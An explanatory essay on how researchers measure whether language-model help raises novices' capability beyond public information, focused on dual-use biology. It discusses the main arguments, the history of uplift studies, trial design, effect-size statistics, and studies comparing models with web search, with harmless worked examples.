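# Whether help from a language model adds capability beyond public information

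## The question: having information and being able to use it

A large language model is a program that is trained on enormous amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. Much of what these models can explain about dangerous technical subjects, especially biology, comes from papers, textbooks and forums that anyone can read. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much risk a model adds when its answers repeat public material. Some think it adds little. Others think people can do things with a model that they could not do with the public material alone. The dispute depends on the difference between having information and being able to use it, which is easiest to see in harmless examples.

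Suppose someone buys a small telescope and a camera to detect a planet around another star, as some amateur astronomers do. When a large planet crosses in front of its star, the star dims by about one percent, and modest equipment can record the dip. Free, correct research papers describe the method. The newcomer opens one and reads that the observers calibrated their frames with darks and flats, performed differential aperture photometry and detrended the light curve against airmass.

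That sentence contains nothing secret or wrong, but a newcomer can't use it. Part of the trouble is vocabulary, such as "airmass", which means the amount of atmosphere the starlight has passed through. A glossary would fix that but leave out the background, such as why astronomers measure the star against its neighbours (thin cloud dims them all together, so the comparison cancels it). The newcomer also needs to know the order of the work. Flats are pictures of an evenly lit surface, which record dust and uneven sensitivity in the camera. The observer has to take them with the camera at the same angle and focus as during the night, but papers seldom mention this, so a beginner who packs up first loses the chance. When a dip appears in the graph, the beginner can't tell a planet from a star that drifted onto a dusty patch of the sensor. An experienced observer, the kind of reader the paper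 was written for, would know what to check.

### Terms

*Information* is whatever a person can read, hear or watch. *Capability* is what a person can reliably do with the time, tools and help they have. The telescope owner has the information but lacks the capability.

*Uplift* is the difference between what people achieve with a model and what similar people achieve without it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ask whether novices perform better with a model than with the internet alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift more narrowly as the extra ability to cause harm that a user gains beyond what conventional tools allow. The word has no settled meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation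 RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) means help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI, when it uses the word, means the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human user. The guidelines also note that "uplift" suggests a gain, whereas a trial may find no difference or a loss. A model that confidently misleads its user would produce a loss.

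By this definition, a model can provide uplift without containing anything new to science. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that language models mainly threaten to make existing capabilities available to more people, whereas specialised design tools trained on biological data could extend what even the most capable people can do. The debate over public information is almost entirely about the first of these risks.

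The *baseline* is the set of tools that the comparison group may use, usually the internet with AI features blocked. It determines what question a study answers. Almost any model would look impressive if the comparison group had no outside resources, but when that group can use search engines, journal articles and instructional videos, the model has to provide help beyond those sources to show a benefit.

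A *novice* has little or no training in the field that a study tests, but the exact definition varies between documents. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model) discusses help to someone with "a basic technical background". Other studies recruit people with no science background. A chemistry graduate and a history student are both novices in virology, but an explanation that is enough for the graduate may be useless to the history student.

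*Tacit knowledge* is practitioners' know-how that is hard to put into words or seldom written down. Sandbrink distinguishes "somatic" knowledge, the muscle memory of handling an instrument, from "weak" tacit knowledge, the small adjustments that a practitioner could describe but nobody has documented. "Communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in several fields. Sandbrink expected models to do little to lower the barrier posed by somatic knowledge, but to lower the barriers posed by the other two kinds. It is still disputed how much, if at all, a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back.

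### The two positions

According to the public-information argument, a model adds little risk when people can already find what it tells them in public sources. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024, makes this argument. It accepts that models may make it easier for non-experts to get dual-use knowledge, which can serve both helpful and harmful ends, but states that a person who is better than most at searching can already find much of that knowledge, and perhaps all of it. It also argues that information is not enough, because living organisms behave unpredictably and people learn to work with them only through long trial and error.

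AI companies also argue that the information is already public. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reported on conversations in which biosecurity experts got alarming answers from chatbots. A Google spokesperson replied that the company's own biologists had judged its model's answers to be publicly available and not harmful. OpenAI's spokesperson said of a separate case that the user had looked for information already accessible online.

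The best-known reply is that a model can act as an interactive assistant. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) grants that people seeking to do harm have always moved to the newest source of information, from pamphlets to the internet, and expects them to query AI in the same way. But Anthropic thinks AI differs in the assistance it can give. The internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and a website "cannot provide real-time assistance" to someone stuck in an unfamiliar process. A sufficiently advanced model might point its user to the reliable sources, supply know-how that is otherwise tacit, and interpret the user's own data on the spot. Anthropic words this claim conditionally ("may serve as") and accepts that the test is a comparison with the internet.

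In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the concern "is not merely fixed or static knowledge" but that a model could guide a person of average ability through a long process that would otherwise go wrong. He compared this to technical support helping a non-technical customer repair a computer. The customer may need that help even though the computer's manual is public.

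A second reply is that people may not understand the information they can find. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a guest commentary on AI Frontiers, a site devoted to AI debates, says that even where virology knowledge is public, the "jargon-heavy literature is largely indecipherable" to most outsiders. The commentary doesn't measure how many outsiders are unable to follow the literature, or how much a model's paraphrase would help them. The claim is plausible, but it should be tested in a trial.

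Some critics also deny that all the relevant information is public. Amodei writes that search engines never held everything, since genomes are free to download but certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how are not. This objection is independent of the one about assistance. The argument about assistance would still stand if every fact were public, and models might reveal something that a search could not even if they turned out to be poor assistants.

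The public-information argument, as the Bulletin presents it, combines two claims that are in tension, that the information is already out and that information does not get anyone very far. If the papers leave most readers unable to act, then finding all of a model's answers in those papers does not show that the model's users are equally unable to act, though they may be. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, told The New York Times that there is "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need in order to act. Sanderford was playing down one particular transcript, but Anthropic's essay relies on the same distinction to take the risk seriously. Both sides accept that text and ability differ, but they disagree about how much of the difference a model can make up. Checking whether a sentence appears online cannot resolve that disagreement,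 because it is about people's performance.

### Where the question came from

The question took its present form in 2023. That March, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a small comparison in which red teamers, people hired to probe a model for dangerous behaviour, put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and traditional search engines. They finished their research sooner with GPT-4. The report listed as a key driver of risk the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" and compile it in a form that a non-expert could understand.

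A classroom exercise three months later drew far more attention. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, divided non-scientist students and instructors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, none with graduate training in the sciences, into three groups of three or four. Each group had one hour and one computer to test how far several chatbots, including GPT-4 with a limit of 25 questions, would help a non-expert plan a biological attack. The paper concluded from the groups' reports that chatbots were making dangerous expertise accessible to people without training.

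The design does not support that conclusion about uplift. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative exercise, without pre-registration, repeated prompts or detailed records; three groups working separately were the only replication. No group tried the same task with the internet alone, as Sandbrink noted soon afterwards. The students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so it is hard to separate what they got from the chatbots from what they found by searching. They had heard experts lecture on biological risk beforehand, which most novices have not. The exercise shows that the chatbots of 2023 would discuss the subject with beginners, but not whether those beginners got further than a group with only a search engine would have.

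Sandbrink's paper looked at earlier weapons efforts that had failed for reasons other than a lack of documents. The lead scientist of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant written protocols, but still could not make a key procedure work. One hypothesis is that another of the cult's failures came from a basic misunderstanding of the subject matter. Secrecy made it hard for the Soviet and Iraqi programmes to coordinate large teams. Sandbrink asked which of these barriers a language model might lower, and argued that, unlike a search engine, a model can combine many sources, fit an explanation to a non-expert, and bring up considerations that the user did not know to ask about. A laboratory assistant built on such a model might also have helped the cult's scientist with the procedure that failed.

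This argument is about what might have happened, and nobody can rerun the cases to test it. Sandbrink acknowledged that the cult had other reasons for failing, that models still invented facts that could mislead users, and that it was unclear whether the models of the day were better for learning than a search engine. Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for studies that measured models against the internet, but also raised a possibility that such studies would miss. If assistants make a difficult feat look achievable, more groups may attempt it, which raises the chance that one succeeds even if no group becomes more skilled.

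Politicians took up the subject within weeks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a US Senate hearing in July, Amodei reported that Anthropic had studied whether models could supply the harder steps, which require knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. The models could supply some of them, "but incompletely and unreliably", and Amodei expected that to change within two or three years. By November the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was warning that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. Anthropic's assessment has since changed. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, it judges, with some stated uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Outside assessments have been more guarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international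 group of experts, accepts that such information is already on the internet and that models let novices find it and put it in context faster, but describes the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed.

The accounts from 2023 name much the same three functions. Organising means finding scattered material and putting it in a usable order. Explaining includes translating jargon and supplying background that an author took for granted. Troubleshooting is the function a static page is least able to perform, because it depends on what has just gone wrong for the particular user. A model might do one of these well and another badly. For example, it might give the telescope owner an excellent explanation of what a flat is but poor advice about the odd dip in the graph.

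### Help to a person, and a model working alone

All three functions describe help to a person, which a model's own test score does not measure. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend that studies include at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people working with the model. The difference between people with and without the model is the uplift. Comparing people who use the model with the model alone shows whether they contributed anything or merely passed along its answer.

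In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues found that models answering alone often outscored novices who were using models. They concluded that the novices were not getting the strongest available help from the models. A novice may ask the wrong question, leave out an important detail, or overrule a correct answer, so a high score by a model working alone is weak evidence of how well a novice will do with it. The AI Frontiers commentary infers that amateurs could become capable threats, mainly from a test on which several models outscored most expert virologists. Whether amateurs could perform well using those models' answers is still in question. A disappointing trial with novices does not set an upper limit either, because practice or a better interface could help them get more from the same model.

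The division is less clear when a model acts as an agent, carrying out steps with software or equipment instead of describing them. Sandbrink expected that models directing laboratory robots would reduce the need for hands-on skill, and AI Frontiers warns of agents that would spare users the work of interpreting instructions. Users of such agents would need much less explanation. The telescope's owner could record a planet without learning what flats are if an agent connected to the controls took them at the right moment, measured the star and drew the graph.

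## How uplift over the internet is measured

Researchers use randomised controlled trials to test whether a language model helps people beyond what the internet gives them. They randomly assign similar people to two groups, one with internet access and the other with internet access plus language models, then give both groups the same tasks and compare the results. Choices at each step can raise or lower the uplift they find.

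### Running a trial

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them. The people a misuse study most needs to learn about will not volunteer for it, so researchers have to recruit students or professionals, whose motives differ from those of someone who means harm. For the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 adults around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Half of them came from biological fields, so many already knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience.

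Participants also differ in how well they use AI. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of practice. A trial therefore measures the model and its users' skill together, as one organiser of the laboratory trial wrote for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour course on using models before dividing them into groups, so the course alone cannot explain a difference between the groups. A determined user, however, would get far more than four hours of practice.

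Researchers then assign participants to groups at random, which makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, such as patience. In the laboratory trial, an independent statistician assigned the groups using a public source of random numbers, and the staff could not see the list of assignments. Hong and colleagues kept everyone in the main analysis and counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having finished. Dropping such people can bias the comparison. If frustrated participants in the internet-only group quit more often, those who remained would be unusually able or stubborn, and the model would look less useful than it was.

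In part of Zhang and colleagues' study, ten participants alternated between working with models and working without them from one task to the next. Comparing each person's work with and without a model removes the effect of differences in ability, which helps in such a small group, but what a person learns from a model on one task may carry over to the next.

Once both groups start work, the researchers have to keep models away from one of them. In the laboratory trial, the internet-only group could use search engines, databases, online textbooks and YouTube. They could read discussion forums but not post, and they had no email or messaging, so nobody could ask an expert for help. Only the group with a model could ask questions and get answers when troubleshooting. The restrictions make the comparison cleaner, but they also make the baseline more limited than the real internet, where a stuck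 beginner can describe the problem on a forum and wait for a reply.

Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their results. If researchers left it on, the internet-only group would be getting help from a language model, and the measured uplift would shrink. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network. Zhang and colleagues had their control group use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries. Measured uplift also shrinks if participants in the control group cheat by using AI. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with drug trials, where control patients can seldom get the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. To address cheating, researchers monitor use, lend out restricted laptops, or let participants admit to it at the end without penalty. In the laboratory trial's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only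 group reported occasional AI use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

The models can also change during a trial. Companies released two new models during the eight-week laboratory trial, and the participants with model access received both. A provider may also alter a model without announcing it. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests, though it was nominally the same model. A long trial therefore often measures the effect of access to the AI available during that period, and people are using newer models by the time the results come out.

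### Blinding

Scorers may mark work more kindly or more harshly if they know which group produced it, so researchers try to hide the groups from them. In the laboratory trial, two couriers who took no part in the scoring or analysis collected the two groups' samples and mixed them before anyone assessed them. The analysts wrote their code before learning who had been in which group. After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task to match what their own staff could achieve. They did this before the groups were revealed, so they could not have picked the mark that favoured one group.

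Blinding the participants is impossible because they know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Those who get the models may expect to do well and persist for longer, while those who don't may feel unfairly treated and give up, and both reactions would inflate the measured uplift. Overconfidence could lower it if people trust a poor answer because a model gave it. Expectations also shift during a trial. Over the eight weeks in the laboratory, people without models came to believe more strongly that models would have helped them, while those with models came to rate their help lower.

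Whether this is a flaw depends on what researchers want to measure. If they want to know what the model's answers contribute, they should treat the effect of expectations as a distortion. But people outside a trial also know when they are using AI, and if that knowledge makes them persist, it is part of the effect of having access to a model. Paskov and colleagues leave the choice to the researchers, who need to say which effect they are measuring.

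### What a trial counts

An endpoint is the result that a trial measures, and most trials measure answers, plans or physical execution. A researcher could ask the telescope owner what a flat frame is for, request a written plan for the night's observing, or check whether the owner's data show a planet.

Answers are easy to score, and one participant can give many, so even a small trial yields a lot of data. But the question writer has already identified the problem that matters and put it in the right terms, so a correct answer does not show that the participant would have known to ask the question or could act on the reply. Participants can also find published questions online. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found items from two of the tests posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early.

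Writing a plan is more demanding, because participants have to work out the steps and put them in order. Experts judge whether the plan looks sound, but nobody carries it out, so mistakes that would only appear in practice go undetected. Blind scoring is also less reliable for written work than for laboratory samples, because a grader who has read a lot of chatbot prose could guess which group a text came from. Zhang and colleagues found that responses written with models were on average about 38 words longer than those written without them, and were more often step-by-step lists.

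The most demanding trials test whether participants can carry out the physical work. Hong and colleagues gave participants goals without instructions, let them choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and allowed unlimited attempts over 39 four-hour sessions. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project. Any trial must also choose one route to a goal, and one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on that route does not rule it out on others.

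### The size of an effect

Call the success rate in the internet-only group p₀ and the success rate in the group with models p₁. Researchers compare the two in three ways:

- risk difference = p₁ − p₀
- risk ratio = p₁ / p₀
- odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

"Risk" is a term from medicine that here means the chance of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% success rate means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. When success is rare in both groups, their failure rates are almost equal, and the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. When the helped group succeeds fairly often, the odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio, and readers who confuse the two will overestimate the effect.

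The much-quoted figure in the abstract by Zhang and colleagues, that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without them, is an odds ratio, not a ratio of success rates. The novices without models were right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which converts to a success rate of about 18% (0.219 divided by 1.219). So the novices with models were about 3.6 times as accurate, a difference of 13 percentage points. The accuracy figures in the body of the paper, about 5% and over 17%, are consistent with this. The effect is still large. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.63 to 6.87, which on a 5% baseline means a success rate between about 12% and 27%.

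The same odds ratio looks very different on other baselines:

| Success without the model | Success with it, at an odds ratio of 4.16 | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 | 3 points |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 13 points |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 | 31 points |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 | 31 points |

The risk difference is often the most useful of the three figures for judging danger, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. A risk ratio of 4 could mean a rise from one success in a million attempts to four. But a trial's risk difference is hard to apply outside the trial, where the baseline success rate may be far lower than among paid volunteers in an equipped laboratory. All three figures are hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the two success rates.

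### Power

The power of a trial is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. It depends on how many people take part and how many of them succeed. Using pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete a core sequence of three laboratory tasks. They needed about 75 people per group to detect that difference with 90% power, and they got 76 and 77.

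Only about 6% of the participants completed the sequence, four people in one group and five in the other. With numbers that small, different outcomes for two participants could change the result. The researchers later calculated that, at the internet-only group's success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%, so the trial would have missed a near-doubling about two times in three. The confidence interval for the risk ratio, from 0.24 to 2.62, is consistent with anything from a cut in the success rate to about a quarter to an increase of about two and a half times. The result doesn't rule out an effect, but it gives no reason to think that the models had a large one.

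A standard approximation shows how quickly the required numbers grow. For 90% power, with the one-sided 5% test that the trial used, the number of people needed in each group is about

8.6 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

For the planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, this gives 72, close to the researchers' figure. For a rise from 6% to 12%, it gives about 385. The success rate roughly doubles in both cases, but the second trial would need about five times as many people because the gap is 6 percentage points instead of 21.6.

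Recruiting hundreds of novices for eight weeks of laboratory work is expensive, so researchers also look for endpoints that more people reach. Hong and colleagues preregistered an easier milestone for each task, and also recorded how far each participant got through the steps of four of the tasks. Measuring progress this way yields data from every participant, including the great majority who never finish. But progress may not lead to completion. If everyone gets stuck at the same late step, a model that helps people reach it faster has not yet made any of them more capable of completing the whole task.

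### How gains at single steps combine

Small improvements at each step of a project can greatly raise the chance of finishing it. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a novice using the internet has an 80% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 90%, the chance of finishing rises to 35%. The risk ratio is only 1.125 for a single step but 3.2 for the whole project. A trial that tested only one step might therefore underestimate how much the model helps with the whole project.

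Next, suppose that one of the ten steps depends on a manual skill, and that the novice has a 10% chance at that step with or without the model. The chance of finishing is then 1.3% without the model and 3.9% with it. The risk difference falls from 24 percentage points to about 2.5, but the risk ratio is still 2.9. People who point to hands-on skill as a barrier are right that most novices would fail either way, but the number who succeed could still nearly triple, which supports the concern about models. The effect would disappear entirely only if novices always failed at one of the steps, with or without the model.

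That one step would also make the effect much harder to detect. By the approximation above, a trial of the ten-step project would need about 48 people per group without the difficult step and roughly 670 with it.

The steps of a real project are seldom independent, because a careful person tends to do well at all of them. At the extreme, if the same 80% of people pass every step without the model and the same 90% pass every step with it, the project's success rates are also 80% and 90%, the same as for each step. Hong and colleagues allowed for this in their plan. They assumed success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% on the three core tasks without models, and 58%, 85.5% and 63% with them. If success on each task were independent of the others, 13% and 31% of participants would complete all three. The researchers assumed a moderate correlation between two of the tasks, which raised these figures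 to 18.8% and 40.4% and lowered the ratio between them from 2.4 to 2.1.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A step with a 10% chance per attempt has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. To benefit, the novice has to notice each failure and have the time and supplies to start again. A model that doesn't help with the step itself might still help the novice notice failures.

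### The choice of baseline

Measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, 2% of novices succeed at a task with no outside resources, 10% with the internet, 25% with last year's model and 30% with this year's. The risk ratio for this year's model is 15 against no resources, 3 against the internet and 1.2 against last year's model. Only the ratio of 3 bears directly on whether the model adds capability beyond public information. If last year's model will stay available anyway, a company deciding whether to release this year's might care most about the ratio of 1.2.

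Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large cumulative gain. If each model improves the success rate by a factor of 1.2, every individual gain looks small, but after six releases the rate has nearly tripled. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Some company safety policies guard against it by fixing the baseline at a past date.

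Asking people to use the internet without AI is also becoming artificial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that when METR tried to compare programmers' work with and without AI, a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. The keenest users probably stayed away, so the experiment likely underestimated how much AI speeds up work. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put people off as well. METR (2026) also reports that some participants said they took on different kinds of work when they had AI agents, favouring what AI does well. If people choose their own tasks, a difference in how long the tasks take may partly reflect a change in the tasks.

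A later pilot avoided both problems by giving every participant the same task and access to a model. In METR's research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants spent eight hours of active work trying to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. The researchers randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

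That figure compares two models but doesn't compare either with the internet alone, because everyone in the pilot used a model. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed relative to the internet alone, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 halved their speed, people using Fable 5 would be slightly slower than people using only the internet. The pilot also measured time on a programming task where people using the older model eventually reached the same result. Saving three and a half hours on such a task is a different kind of help from enabling a novice to do something they otherwise couldn't. To measure uplift over the internet, METR would need a third group working without AI, and would have to find programmers willing to join it.

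## Finding and organising scattered information

Anyone using public material for an unfamiliar task has to turn a vague aim into questions, find sources that answer them, choose between sources that disagree, and put the information in a workable order. A conventional search engine mainly helps with finding sources, while a language model can attempt all four steps. In experiments on everyday questions, people using models have usually finished sooner than people using search engines, but their answers have rarely been better.

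### From a vague aim to a plan

Search engines work best for people who already know the name of their problem. Suppose a leaking gutter has soaked a bedroom wall in an old brick house, and the paint is peeling. The owner searches for "peeling paint bedroom wall" and gets advice about sanding and primer. Useful pages exist under headings such as "penetrating damp", but the owner has no reason to type that phrase. An internet-only participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues described the same difficulty in biology, saying that without background knowledge the only option was to "dive in" and start sifting through papers.

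A model can work from a long, clumsy description. If a homeowner writes that a patch on an outside wall grows after rain, the model can name the likely causes and suggest how to tell them apart. The homeowner still has to know which details to mention, unless the model prompts for them. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, an eye-tracking study, describes students using AI to clarify a problem and suggest keywords, then confirming the facts with a search engine.

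Once the owner knows the word "damp", a search engine finds dozens of pages in a second. It also shows who published them, which helps anyone who knows that a company selling damp treatments has a financial interest in diagnosing damp. A model may answer from its training or search the web and summarise the results, but models don't always search well. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary of work by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, when six popular models with web-search tools answered questions about the news, their weakest point was finding the relevant reports.

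Some pages on damp recommend a cement-based plaster, while others recommend only lime, on the grounds that cement traps water. The right choice depends on the wall. An old solid brick wall dries by evaporation through its surface, so a dense plaster can hold the water in. A modern cavity wall relies much less on drying this way. Search results show the owner the disagreement without explaining it. A model that is given the age of the house can explain why the advice differs, but it can also recommend one plaster and leave the owner unaware that there was a choice.

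Finally, the owner has to mend the gutter and let the wall dry, which may take months, before replastering and painting. Websites tend to cover these jobs separately, and no website covers this particular house. Someone who follows the plastering guide first will ruin the new plaster. A model differs most from a conventional search engine here, because it can write out the whole sequence in one reply, while a search engine returns documents for the reader to combine. But to check the sequence, the owner would have to understand why each job comes before the next.

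### Speed and accuracy

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, measured how much time a model saves on a small task of this kind. They randomly assigned 90 people to use either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5 to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length, so each choice required four measurements and some arithmetic. People with the model took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for people with the search engine. On four routine pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 95% and 92%.

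The difference in time came partly from the queries. People using the search engine often typed little more than the name of one car, then collected the numbers from the pages they opened. People using the model put more of the problem into a single query and let the model collect the numbers and divide them.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises two later comparisons with similar findings. Kaiser and colleagues asked people to pick the best of several options using either Google or ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and did no worse. Liang and colleagues had people use both Bing Chat and Bing's ordinary search across 24 tasks. People felt more successful with the chatbot and put in less effort, but their results were no better.

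Two studies of university students suggest that language models save time partly because users skip checks. In *Rethinking Search* (2025), students who used only GPT finished a set of academic problems in about 19 minutes on average, students who used only Google took about 24, and students who used both took about 30 and were the most accurate. *Search in Transition* (2026) reports the same order for English test problems, with average times of 24, 31 and 35 minutes. If the students who used both tools were also more careful, the tools may explain little of the extra accuracy.

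In most of these experiments, people could find the answers with or without the model, so it saved them time but didn't enable anything new. OpenAI's early comparison of GPT-4 with search engines also found that the model saved time. On a long project, saving time can add capability, because a beginner who has to look up hundreds of things may give up. At 1.8 minutes saved per question, 500 questions would take 15 fewer hours. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people persist longer with a model.

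### What people see and what they learn

Someone who reads several web pages may come across more than someone who reads one summary. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared the variety of claims in the output of 27 models with the variety in Google results. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, split the responses into separate claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species:

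D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims that fall into group i. If four claims are equally common, D is 4. If one of the four makes up 97% and the others 1% each, D is about 1.2, because a reader would almost always see the same claim.

All 27 models scored below the search results on diversity. The top 40 Google pages for each topic averaged 3,110, and GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, so search was at least 18.7% more diverse. Models scored higher when they drew on retrieved web pages, and larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Variety has risen over time in most model families.

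The gap is hard to apply to a single user, who won't read 40 pages or ask a question 200 ways. Variety also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Forty pages about damp walls would contain plenty of bad advice, and a novice might do better with a narrower set of correct claims. Losing variety matters most when the correct advice is uncommon. Wright and colleagues chose well-documented topics, so their results are limited evidence about specialised technical material.

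*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared GPT systems with ordinary web search on recent events, and the result was less one-sided. A GPT system that nearly always searched the web covered 72% of the relevant concepts on average, slightly more than the 67% in ordinary search results. One that searched less covered 51%. A model that searches may therefore find about as much as a person would, at least on topics in the news.

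People also seem to learn less from a finished summary. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Melumad and Yun argue that people who learn from a model's summary risk developing shallower knowledge than people who search the web, even when the core facts are the same, because they don't have to find and combine the sources themselves. In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators judged advice that participants had written after learning about a topic. Without knowing which tool each writer had used, they rated advice from people who had used a model as less helpful and were less willing to follow it. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), Melumad and Yun conclude that models may be less useful than web search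 for learning how to do things.

That conclusion would count against uplift, but the experiments tested it only indirectly. Readers' opinions of written advice do not show whether the writer could carry it out. The participants also had little reason to try hard. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice.

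In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) followed people for longer and in their everyday surroundings. They randomly assigned participants to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google for at least ten minutes a day over eight days. The Google group removed the AI summaries from their results. On a final knowledge test, the ChatGPT group did worse on average than the Google group, especially on questions that required judgement, such as comparing two meal plans.

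Diaries from the eight days suggest why participants with ChatGPT learned less. They let the model select much of the information and felt less in control of the selection. ChatGPT also tended to give ready-made solutions rather than the principles behind them, and the conversational format may have led people to explore less of the subject. A ready-made meal plan is a good result for someone who only wants a plan. The test measured what people had learned, but someone who still has the model can ask it again, so they can be more capable with it even if they have learned less. Learning less becomes a handicap when they have to judge whether the model's plan is any good.

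### When people already have the key paper

One task in the study by Zhang and colleagues, Long-Form Virology, comes closest to directly testing finding information as a separate function. Participants worked on this planning exercise entirely on a computer for up to 13 hours. They all received the key published paper at the start and had two hours to study it before working through six parts. The internet-only group averaged 0.582 and the group with models averaged 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the study's seven other benchmarks, people with models did better than those without.

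Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving participants the paper removed most of the benefit of a model, because the task became interpreting a paper instead of finding literature. Scale AI, the company that led the study, also says in its summary that the paper probably reduced the model's benefit. One internet-only participant wrote that a model seemed less necessary for this task than for those that involved retrieving and summarising a lot of information.

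If this explanation is right, a model helps a novice in much the same way as an expert who tells them which paper to read. People who already know the right paper would gain little from the model, so the public-information argument would be strongest for them. It would be weaker for outsiders, who may have access to the paper without knowing they need it.

Several faults in the task affect this explanation to different degrees. The researchers accidentally left a section out of the participants' instructions. That section accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in the last part of the task, so they marked people on the other seven. Both groups of people had the same instructions and marking, so the mistake mainly spoils the comparison between people and models working alone.

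Refusals also lowered the scores of models working alone, because two of the four models refused most or all requests. Refusals could also have weakened the help participants got, which would be another reason for the lack of an advantage. However, across the whole study, about 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

The researchers did not give the models the paper. This put models working alone at a disadvantage, but they still consistently found and cited appropriate literature. Not having the paper also meant that a model working from other sources could give participants advice that did not fit the paper they were using.

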